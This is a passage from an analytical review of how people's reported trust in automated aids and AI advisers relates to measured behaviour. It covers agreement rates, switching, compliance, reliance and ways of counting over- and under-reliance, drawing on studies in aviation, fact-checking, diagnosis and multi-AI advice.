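The kind of behaviour may also matter. In two papers, people who trusted the aid more were somewhat more likely to accept its silence (reliance), but no more likely to act on its alerts (compliance). Huegli and colleagues' correlations average 0.16 for reliance and −0.12 for compliance, and Davenport and Bustamante's figures are 0.17 and −0.06. If researchers combined both kinds of response in one agreement rate, they could find almost no relation with trust.

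Chien and colleagues found positive correlations with compliance, as did Pharmer and colleagues, so the pattern is not universal. But the pattern is still a reason not to treat all 25 figures as estimates of the same thing.

Wiczorek and Meyer's study may also fit the pattern. They reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance, but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which was not significant. Patton notes that this omission may skew the average. Researchers tend to report significant correlations, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high. Patton also had to exclude many papers that lacked the necessary statistics.

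### Recent results from aviation and fact-checking

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator. Each aviator handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could turn on automation for any task, and the program prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Before the trials, they completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the 12-item Jian scale.

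Aviators who tended to trust automation more in general also reported more trust in the system they used. But neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they turned it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts. Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour.

The sample is too small to establish such a gap. With 17 people, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.48. A comparison between 17 people has about a one-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31, the value expected in the earlier example. Four trials per person help somewhat, but Ranes and colleagues report no correlations or confidence intervals for these relations, so readers can't tell how strong a relation the data rule out.

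A lack of variation in trust is a less likely explanation, because the aviators' trust scores varied considerably. However, they used the automation about equally often when it was 70% accurate and when it was 90% accurate. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to people with four tasks to manage. If so, even an aviator who doubted the automation would have had good reason to turn it on.

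*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clear relation between agreement and reported trust. In it, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw whether the AI predicted it was true or false and how certain the AI was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. All participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. They then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

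Half of the AI's predictions were wrong. Participants used its prediction in 73% of the cases where it was right and 36% of the cases where it was wrong, or 55% overall. Afterwards they completed a ten-item trust questionnaire. Those who reported more trust tended to have used the AI's predictions more often (correlation 0.425, 95% confidence interval about 0.31 to 0.53).

This correlation is high for a study with only eight decisions per person. One reason may be that participants chose directly whether to use the AI's prediction, whereas an agreement rate also counts matches where the person made no decision about using the aid. The questionnaire was also close in meaning to this choice, since several items ask about willingness to rely on the system, such as whether the person would "feel comfortable acting on the information" it gave.

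*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, calls the same score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. If that label is right, 0.425 is partly a correlation between people's stated willingness to rely on the AI and their actual reliance. The correlation with trust as an attitude could be lower.

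#### Negative correlations in every group

Warren and colleagues also report the correlation between trust and agreement for each group. It was −0.35 for people who saw explanations of uncertainty, −0.17 for those who saw explanations of the verdict, and −0.35 for those who saw neither. These figures cannot all be correct if the overall correlation is 0.425.

Combining groups can turn negative correlations into a positive one only if the groups differ greatly in both trust and behaviour. The three groups here hardly differed in either, with average trust scores of 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the AI's prediction in 52%, 58% and 54% of cases. Differences this small could raise the combined correlation by only about 0.01.

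The combined figure is probably correct, because it matches the slope, standard error and explained variance that Warren and colleagues report for the same relation. The negative figures may belong to a different pair of measures, because their average, weighted by group size, is −0.29, the same correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence documents.

This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Sun repeats the negative figures as correlations between trust and agreement without commenting on the conflict. Misplaced minus signs alone would not explain the conflict, because group correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 would give a combined correlation of about 0.30, not 0.425. The 0.425 is therefore provisional.

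### Checking the aid as a sign of distrust

Researchers can also measure how closely people check an aid, on the assumption that people check less when they trust more. The fact-checking study gives some support for this assumption. Participants who reported more trust said they had used the evidence less often in their decisions (r = −0.29) and the AI's own explanations more often (r = 0.26). Sun adds that participants accepted the AI's prediction in 50% of cases where they used the evidence and 64% of cases where they did not.

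These figures depend on what participants said they used. A log of which documents they opened would have been less informative, because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three opened none. Many evidently looked at the evidence whether or not they trusted the AI.

Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring measured by eye movements, about twice the size of the average for dependence. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. An eye tracker can also record it continuously without interrupting the task.

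However, this average is based on three correlations from two studies. Two of them, −0.25 and −0.27, come from the same 35 people in a study by Hergeth and colleagues (2016) and differ only in the kind of trust measured. With 35 people, a correlation of −0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.55 to 0.08. The third correlation, −0.41, comes from six operators in Muir and Moray's research.

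Patton also left out a study that found a positive correlation. Pak and colleagues (2012) let 45 participants reveal extra information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. Those who trusted the automation more revealed the information more often (r = 0.35). Including this study changes the average correlation from −0.31 to −0.14. Patton excluded it because revealing and reading information takes much more effort than a glance. This is a fair distinction, but effort alone cannot explain the positive correlation, since reading evidence documents also took effort and was associated with lower trust.

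Where people look also matters. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* (2025) reports that drivers with higher trust looked at displays inside the vehicle longer and more often, particularly when the automation was driving or during handovers. They also looked at the displays sooner, especially at a tablet. Drivers may be checking the automation when they look at a display that shows what it is doing, but looking at a tablet may mean they have stopped checking. Researchers who counted both as monitoring could conclude that trusting drivers monitor more.

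People may also look less because they are busy. Patton describes two experiments in which participants spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose. Reported trust stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that trust rose in both.

### Correlations between averages

In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to an AI's answer. Two groups of 30 people answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its accuracy, which was 71% for the doctors and one science group. For the other science group, the AI was 64% accurate and overstated its confidence.

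Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Rating their trust seems to have had little effect on people's behaviour. In a separate check, people who rated their trust switched in 49% of disagreements, and people who did not rate it switched in 50%.

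Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether each trust rating predicted the participant's next choice. They kept only the cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, pooled these cases across everyone in the same setting, and grouped them by the latest trust rating. They then calculated the switch fraction in each group and correlated these fractions with the ratings, giving more weight to groups with more cases. The correlation is therefore based on at most 11 averages, one for each possible rating, rather than on hundreds of separate decisions.

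Averaging decisions at each trust rating raises the correlation because it removes most of the variation that trust does not explain. Suppose participants use every rating from 0 to 10 equally often, and their chance of switching to the advice when they disagree with it rises evenly from 30% at 0 to 70% at 10. With enough cases, the average switching rates at the 11 ratings lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across single decisions, the correlation is only about 0.25, because people still keep their own answer in 30% of disagreements at the highest rating and switch in 30% at the lowest.

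The correlation between averages also says nothing about how much difference trust makes. It would be 1 in all three of these cases:

| Chance of switching at trust 0 | Chance of switching at trust 10 | Correlation between bin averages | Correlation across single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 70% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.51 |

With real data, chance variation in each bin would lower the correlation between averages, especially when the effect of trust is small. A correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that switching rose steadily with trust in that setting. Readers need the switch fractions or a correlation across individual decisions to tell how strongly trust and switching are related.

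In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. These differences are large in practice but would produce modest correlations across single decisions. For the correct diagnoses, the correlation between low trust and rejection would be about 0.17 if trust was low in a tenth of the cases and 0.28 if it was low in half of them.

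#### Trying to infer trust

A strong correlation between averages also does not mean a researcher can work out someone's trust from a few choices. In the example where switching rises from 30% to 70%, the average rating is 5. Seeing a person switch once raises the best estimate of that person's trust only to 5.8, and seeing them keep their own answer once lowers it to 4.2.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from records of the interaction, so that an AI could adapt to its user without asking for ratings. They used 45 sessions to develop five methods and another 30 to test them. The simplest method estimated trust from the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. Another compared the AI's accuracy so far with the accuracy of the user's first answers. Two others gave more weight to recent results, and one of these also used the AI's confidence. The last was a regression model that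 predicted how trust would change after each problem.

The estimates had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with the ratings in the test sessions. They were poor at finding moments of low or high trust, which the AI would need to recognise to adapt. No method scored above 0.5 for this on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the relevant moments and raises few false alarms.

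This shows how hard it is to infer a person's trust from basic interaction data, even in the same kind of experiment that produced correlations of up to 0.95. It doesn't directly test whether agreement reveals trust, because the four simpler methods used how well the AI and the user had performed and ignored whether the user followed the advice.

### People, moments and conditions

Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgment. A study can relate the two by comparing different people, the same person at different moments, or groups working under different conditions. These comparisons can produce very different correlations.

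The analysis of trust bins mixes differences between people with changes within them. Suppose one participant always rates the AI 3 and switches in 30% of disagreements, while another always rates it 8 and switches in 70%. Switching rises with trust in the combined data, even though neither person's trust changed. The same pattern would appear if both participants moved between ratings of 3 and 8 and switched more often when their trust was higher. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge a related problem in their later experiments, where people with generally low trust contribute more of the low-trust cases.

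Researchers can isolate changes within people by comparing each rating and choice with that person's own average. If trust and switching differ only between people, an AI that adapts to its user could set its behaviour once for each user, but if they change together within a person, it would need to keep track of those changes.

All 25 correlations in Patton's review compare people with one another, so the low average does not rule out a strong relation between agreement and reported trust within each person. Lasting differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings to everything, can hide a relation in these comparisons, but they cancel out when researchers compare each person with their own average.

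#### Better and worse aids

When studies compare conditions, trust and dependence usually rise and fall together. Patton found six papers that varied an aid's accuracy, and in all six, trust and dependence both rose with accuracy. Patton suggests this may be one reason researchers came to believe that dependence measures trust. However, Patton and Wickens found that higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Where researchers measure dependence as agreement, part of even that smaller increase would come from higher baseline agreement.

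Combining conditions can also create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. Suppose one group uses a poor aid and an equally large group uses a better one. Average trust is 3.5 out of 7 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Average agreement is 70% in the first group and 80% in the second, with a standard deviation of five percentage points in each. If trust and agreement are uncorrelated within each group, their correlation in the combined data is still 0.5.

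Baseline agreement could account for the whole correlation in this example. If people are right 80% of the time, making the aid 17 percentage points more accurate raises baseline agreement by about ten points. People might notice the improvement and trust the aid more without becoming more willing to change their answers. The researcher would then find a sizeable correlation between trust and agreement, even though trust had no effect on behaviour.

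#### Different sources of advice

When people compare different kinds of adviser, they can even rely more on the one they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes a study in which students thought aloud and gave interviews about answers from AI and from human experts. They relied on the AI more but trusted it less, and they doubted its competence because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics.

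According to the paper, different things shape trust and reliance. The students' trust depended on how knowledgeable they thought a source was, while social factors, which favoured the AI, had more influence on which source they used. Interviews like these cannot show how strongly trust and reliance are related. They also compare an AI with people, so they do not imply that people will rely more on an AI they distrust than on another AI. But they do show why a researcher could not rank a student's sources by trust from how often the student used each one.

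### Common causes and reverse causation

Even a genuine correlation within one condition may arise because relying on an aid leads people to trust it, as Sheridan suggested, rather than the other way around. Most studies cannot rule this out because participants report their trust after making their choices.

In the fact-checking study, trust and checking probably influenced each other. One participant told Warren and colleagues, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another found the AI less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so people who checked carefully had many chances to find errors, reject those verdicts and later report low trust. This would produce a positive correlation between trust and agreement even if all the participants had started with the same level of trust.

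Srinivasan and Thomason reduce this problem by comparing each trust rating with the person's next decision, which cannot have influenced the rating. But something else could still influence both. For example, a participant who has just seen the AI get several answers right may rate it highly and also switch to its next answer. If the recent successes lead directly to the switch, the rating will predict the switch without causing it. Lasting differences between people could have a similar effect. Someone who knows little science may rate the AI highly and also switch often, because almost any help is useful to them.

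Patton cites three papers that used mediation analysis to study whether an aid's accuracy raises people's trust, which in turn raises their dependence on the aid. The method tests whether the link between accuracy and dependence weakens after adjusting for trust. In all three papers, trust accounted for some of the link, which is consistent with this explanation. But researchers in such experiments control only the aid's accuracy. If people who see more of the aid's successes both trust it more and depend on it more, trust can appear to increase dependence even when it doesn't.

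Experiments come closer to testing the effect of trust when they change people's opinion of an aid without changing the aid itself. Bowden and colleagues (2021) varied how reliable participants thought the automation was but kept its actual reliability the same. Trust and dependence again rose together. Because the aid itself did not improve, this result is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation across people. It still does not isolate the effect of trust, because people who believe an aid is usually right may follow it for that reason alone.

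## What changes agreement while trust stays the same?

People can start to follow an aid more or less often without reporting any change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied 80 people who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the split was always 51 to 49. Participants chose a colour, saw an automated recommendation and chose again. Over 300 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half.

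The switch fraction rose by about two percentage points per block of 50 pictures in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants also rated their trust after every ten pictures, and this reported trust stayed level in both groups.

Participants received no feedback, so it isn't obvious how their behaviour could follow the aid's accuracy. Possibly, accuracy changes which answers the aid contradicts. An aid that is always right contradicts only wrong answers, which people are often unsure of. But if a person is right 70% of the time and the aid only 50%, then 70% of the contradicted answers are right, and people tend to be more confident in right answers. How often people switch to the aid's answer could therefore follow its accuracy without any change in trust.

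Lack of feedback may not explain why trust stayed level. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which participants received feedback, and their trust still did not change with the aid's accuracy.

### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Someone who rates their trust in an aid at six out of ten may use it on a task where they rate their own confidence at four, and ignore it on a task where they rate their confidence at eight.

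Lee (1992) tested this in a thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, using a simulated pasteurization plant where operators could leave three controllers on automatic or work them by hand. A statistical model of operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases towards or away from automation explained 61% to 87% of the variance in their use of it. This is far more than the correlations across people would suggest, but the model used data from each operator over time and included their individual biases, so trust and self-confidence alone would explain less.

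Patton examined the idea in three experiments. In the first, 150 students had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full, while also matching package codes. An aid that was right 13 times out of 15 told them when to dispatch. After working with and without the aid, they chose whether to have it on for the next block, once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

Students who never turned the aid on trusted it less than the others did, but students who turned it on once reported similar trust to those who turned it on twice. Self-confidence differed between all three groups and was lowest among those who used the aid most. But students gave these ratings after the block they had chosen, so their experience in that block may have affected their self-confidence.

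In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to spot which other ship was hunting or shadowing them. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%. When they could choose whether to turn it on, their use of it had a correlation of 0.25 with trust, and subtracting self-confidence from trust raised this only to 0.27. Neither correlation was quite significant. People who were less accurate without the aid were no more likely to turn it on (r = 0.01 between unaided accuracy and use).

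The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and varied the number of other ships. In the group that started with two ships, average trust was 3.20 with two ships and 3.21 with 15. Self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, and use of the aid rose from 45% to at least 70%. Across all conditions, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The strongest of these correlations explains only about 10% of the variance in use.

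#### Confidence in a single answer

Patton's participants decided whether to turn an aid on, but self-confidence also affects what people do after they see the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. After adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Someone who would switch half the time at one level of confidence would therefore switch about 37% of the time when one point more confident.

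*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that, when people wrote plans with AI advice, those with more confidence in their own planning submitted plans less like the AI's, and those with more confidence in the AI submitted plans more like the AI's.

One experiment contradicts Lee and Moray's proposal. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to sort simulated products as intact or faulty, with an aid that was either more or less accurate than they were. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but self-confidence had no effect on reliance. Patton suggests that self-confidence may matter more when people choose whether to turn an aid on than when it is always present. The results for single answers suggest that Wiczorek and Meyer's confidence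 ratings, collected once per block, may instead have missed the doubts about particular cases that lead people to switch.

### Workload and difficulty

People sometimes follow an aid they doubt because they lack time. Another reason, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, is that relying on flawed automation saves mental effort for other tasks. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley listed workload, trust and risk among the influences on automation use, but warned that these factors interact and that differences between people make use hard to predict.

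The evidence since then is mixed. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on automation when tasks were harder, and two that suggest the opposite. Chien and colleagues (2019) found that a heavier load raised both trust and compliance with alerts, while people relied most on the absence of alerts under the lighter load. Zhang and Yang (2017) found that load affected neither trust nor reliance.

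Patton's own results suggest that it matters which task gets harder. In the truck experiment, harder package codes lowered students' accuracy at dispatching trucks from 63% to 57% and raised their reported workload, but they used the dispatching aid about as often as before. Their confidence in dispatching trucks had hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that they needed more help. In the ship experiments, where the aid helped with the task that became harder, use rose from 52% with five ships to 63% with 20, and from 45% with two ships to 83% with 28.

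Believing that a case is hard may be enough to make people agree with automated advice more often. Schwark and colleagues (2010) told participants that some trials would be difficult, regardless of how difficult they were, and participants agreed with the automation more often on those trials. The researchers did not check whether participants found those trials harder, so the label may have raised agreement in another way, such as by hinting that they should use the aid.

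Studies that measure only agreement can miss or reverse an effect of difficulty, because harder cases also lower baseline agreement. Suppose an aid is always 90% accurate, and a harder task lowers a person's unaided accuracy from 90% to 70%. If errors are independent, baseline agreement falls from 82% to 66%. Even if the person's switch fraction rises from 40% to 60%, their agreement rate falls from 89% to 86%. A researcher who saw only the agreement rate would conclude that the person followed the aid less when the task was harder.

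### False alarms and misses

As in the baggage scanner example, false alarms should mainly make people less likely to comply with alerts, and misses should mainly make them less likely to rely on the system when it gives no alert. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) describes this pattern, but the pattern could arise because one kind of error is more noticeable or damages trust more.

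Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. In their experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right, and the other three were 70% accurate, with one biased towards false alarms, one towards misses and one towards neither.

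Misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts on both the Jian and the Chancey questionnaires. But participants complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Yamani also reports that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance on silence. If that is right, participants' trust can be partly inferred from how they responded to alerts, but little can be inferred from how they responded to silence.

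Two groups with equal trust could have very different agreement rates. Suppose an aid sounds an alert in 10% of cases. People with a version prone to false alarms act on 60% of alerts and accept 95% of silences, so they agree with it in 91.5% of cases. People with a version prone to misses act on 95% of alerts and accept 60% of silences, so they agree in only 63.5%. If the aid sounded an alert in half of all cases, both groups would agree with it 77.5% of the time.

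Trust may in fact have changed in the drone experiment. Perhaps participants with the false-alarm-prone aid trusted its alerts less and its silence more, and a questionnaire about the system as a whole averaged the two. If so, the behaviour was a finer measure of trust than the questionnaire. Researchers could test this by asking people separately how much they trust the alerts and the silence.

### Agreement among several advisers

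People may follow advice more readily when several advisers give it. The first study in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting either someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered each case, saw the advice and answered again. Every AI was right in 70% of cases.

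When there was more than one AI, Tsuchiya and Baba counted agreement with the majority. Each cell below gives the agreement rate and then the switch fraction.

| Task | Number of AIs | Unanimous | One dissents | Two dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 97%, 84% | 73%, 44% | – |
| Income | 5 | 99%, 88% | 90%, 74% | 53%, 30% |
| Reoffending | 3 | 91%, 56% | 70%, 28% | – |
| Reoffending | 5 | 94%, 67% | 85%, 38% | 67%, 21% |
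| Dating | 3 | 93%, 63% | 67%, 35% | – |
| Dating | 5 | 94%, 65% | 79%, 42% | 61%, 28% |

With three AIs, people switched nearly twice as often when the AIs were unanimous as when one dissented. With five, a single dissenter clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop in the income task was not significant. General trust in the AIs cannot explain these differences, because each participant had the same AIs throughout and saw both unanimous and divided advice.

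The agreement rates are harder to interpret. The formula linking agreement to the switch fraction implies that, before seeing any advice, people matched about 80% of the unanimous recommendations from three AIs, but only 49% to 58% of the divided ones. These estimates are rough because they rely on averages across people, but they suggest that the gap in agreement between unanimous and divided recommendations was at least as large before the advice as after it, probably because AIs and people tend to agree on easy cases.

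It is also unclear how much of the extra switching came from social pressure. Unanimous advice was right more often, so it made sense to follow it more. Tsuchiya and Baba think both this reasoning and pressure to conform played a part. Participants reported little pressure, averaging 1.0 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. A second study gave the AIs human faces and names. Across the two studies, people who felt more pressure switched significantly more in two of 12 groups (r = 0.42 in each). Chance alone would produce at least two such results about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence for pressure.

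### Convenience, stakes and responsibility

Some sources of advice are easier to use than others. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, who relied on AI more but trusted it less, avoided asking teaching staff for fear of looking incompetent. One student said of AI, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". AI was also available at any hour.

The study was qualitative and included only eight graduate students, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is. The researchers recorded what the students said about their reliance rather than logging their everyday use of AI. Convenience also mainly affects how often people consult a source, and a student who asks an AI every night may still reject many of its answers.

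High stakes may make people less willing to give up their own answers. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, participants with a single AI switched in 54% of disagreements about income but 33% of those about reoffending. The AIs were equally accurate, and participants in the two tasks gave similar ratings of whether the AI was more intelligent than they were (3.5 and 3.4 out of 6). Tsuchiya and Baba had reminded those in the reoffending task of its real-world importance, and one participant wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility". But the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes.

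Responsibility can also have the opposite effect, if people follow an AI so that they can blame it for mistakes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* cites earlier research that raises this possibility. It also cites work in legal and organizational settings where reliance varied more with pressure to account for decisions than with measured trust. Asking people to justify their decisions could therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on whether they find it easier to defend following the aid or overruling it.

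How often an aid offers advice can affect how readily users accept it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that when an AI sometimes gave no recommendation, this affected how readily expert users accepted its later advice. The paper reports no clear evidence that a change in their confidence in the AI explained the effect.

### Correcting for these causes

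Whether a cause of agreement other than trust distorts a study depends on what the study compares. If everyone has the same heavy workload, average agreement may change while the correlation between trust and agreement across people stays much the same. If workload varies between people but is unrelated to trust, it adds noise and weakens the correlation. If busier people also trust the aid less, workload biases the correlation.

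| Cause | Effect on agreement | What to record or control |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | lowers switching | confidence in each first answer, before the advice |
| Workload and difficulty | often raise switching, but difficulty lowers baseline agreement | pre-advice choices, difficulty and competing tasks |
| False alarms | lower compliance with alerts | responses to alerts and to silence, separately |
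| Misses | lower reliance on silence | responses to alerts and to silence, separately |
| Unanimous advisers | raise switching | how the advisers divided on each case |
| Convenience | raises use, with an unclear effect on switching | when people consult each source, and the effort it takes |
| Stakes and responsibility | can raise or lower switching | consequences of errors, varied at random within one task |

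Self-confidence is the easiest of these to correct for, since people can rate it in seconds. Researchers should collect the rating before showing the advice, because the advice can change how confident people are. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high even after the AI was gone.

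Subtracting self-confidence from trust is a common but noisy correction. If both ratings have a reliability of 0.8, have equal variance and correlate at 0.4, the reliability of the difference is only 0.67. Patton tried to avoid this noise by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use of the automation less well than the difference did (r = 0.24, against 0.32).

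Entering trust and self-confidence separately in a regression, instead of subtracting one from the other, can reveal a relation between trust and use that self-confidence partly hid. If the two ratings had equal variance in Patton's third experiment, the published correlations imply that people who trusted the aid more were also slightly more self-confident (r of about 0.2). Adjusting for self-confidence would then raise the standardized relation between trust and use from 0.12 to about 0.19.

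Workload is harder to correct for with a questionnaire. In the same experiment, the number of ships predicted use of the aid, but people's ratings of workload and difficulty did not predict it after the other factors were included in the model. It is therefore safer for experimenters to set the difficulty than to ask participants about it afterwards. Adjusting for workload ratings can also remove part of the effect of trust, because someone who trusts an aid may check it less and so feel less busy.

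## Does a high agreement rate show that trust is well placed?

An agreement rate counts matches with both right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people were right to follow the advice. In the earlier example, the person is right in 80 of 100 cases without the aid, the aid is right in 90, and they initially disagree in 26. The aid is right in 18 of these disagreements and the person in the other eight. Suppose the person switches to the aid's answer in 11 of the 18 and in two of the eight.

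Two measures describe how well the person chose when to switch. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person adopts the advice, here 11 ÷ 18, or 61%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the first answer, here 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both definitions to Schemmer and colleagues. Like the switch fraction, both exclude cases where the first answer matched the advice.

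The person's final correct answers are the 72 that both the person and the aid had right, 11 that the person corrected by following the aid, and six that the person kept when the aid was wrong. Final accuracy is therefore 89%, compared with 80% for the person alone and 90% for the aid alone.

But the same 13 switches could have led to a different final accuracy. If the aid had been right every time the person switched, final accuracy would have been 93%. If the person had switched in all eight cases where the aid was wrong and in only five where it was right, it would have been 77%. The agreement rate is 87% and the switch fraction is 50% in all three versions.

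In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate how much the accuracy of people's decisions can vary at the same agreement rate. If an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations, they could be right anywhere from a third of the time to every time, depending on which recommendations they reject.

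### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers count them in at least three ways, which give very different figures for the person in the example.

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the aid was wrong (over-reliance) or right (under-reliance) | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% | 7 ÷ 18 = 39% |
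| All wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or all right ones (under-reliance) | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 7 ÷ 90 = 8% |
| All disagreements | 2 ÷ 26 = 8% | 7 ÷ 26 = 27% |

Over-reliance rises to four cases in the second row because in two cases the person and the aid made the same mistake from the start. This count makes over-reliance look like the person's main problem, while under the other two methods the problem looks like under-reliance. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review uses the third method.

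Counting shared mistakes as over-reliance has the same drawback as the agreement rate. Someone who never looked at the aid would still make two of its ten mistakes and so score 20%. However, researchers who run a one-step experiment can't separate shared mistakes from those the aid caused.

Raees and Papangelis trace these differences to three views of appropriate reliance. Of their 22 experiments, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table shows how each view applies to the 100 cases.

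| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 72 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 11 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 7 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
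| right | wrong | right | 6 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, reliance is appropriate whenever the final answer is right, so the share of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy, 89%. The appropriateness view considers only the 26 disagreements and measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The dominance view uses odds ratios instead of proportions to measure whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

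The appropriateness view fits questions about influence best, because it leaves out answers the person would have given anyway. The dominance view's labels can be misleading. Under the dominance view, a person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most other researchers would say this person relied on the aid correctly.

### Should agreement match the aid's accuracy?

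Wang and Pynadath's standard is that people's agreement with a robot should match its reliability, but the two can match even when people follow wrong recommendations. A person who followed an 80% accurate aid only when it was right would agree with it 80% of the time. So would a person who followed all of its wrong recommendations and rejected a quarter of its right ones.

If a person answering a yes-or-no question has no information except the advice of an aid that is right 80% of the time, the ideal agreement rate is 100%. Always following the aid gives 80% accuracy. Following it in a random 80% of cases gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, because the person rejects many more right recommendations than wrong ones. Psychologists call this second strategy probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right.

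Considering advice can leave people less accurate than they would be with no aid. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a user who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the recommendations at random. After rejecting one, the user has less time to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 55%.

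A user who can tell good advice from bad moderately well, accepting 70% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, raises their accuracy to 66%. This is better than working alone but worse than always accepting the advice. Even a weak aid can help a user who is much better at telling good advice from bad. A user who accepts 90% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones would reach 68% accuracy with an aid that is right only 55% of the time.

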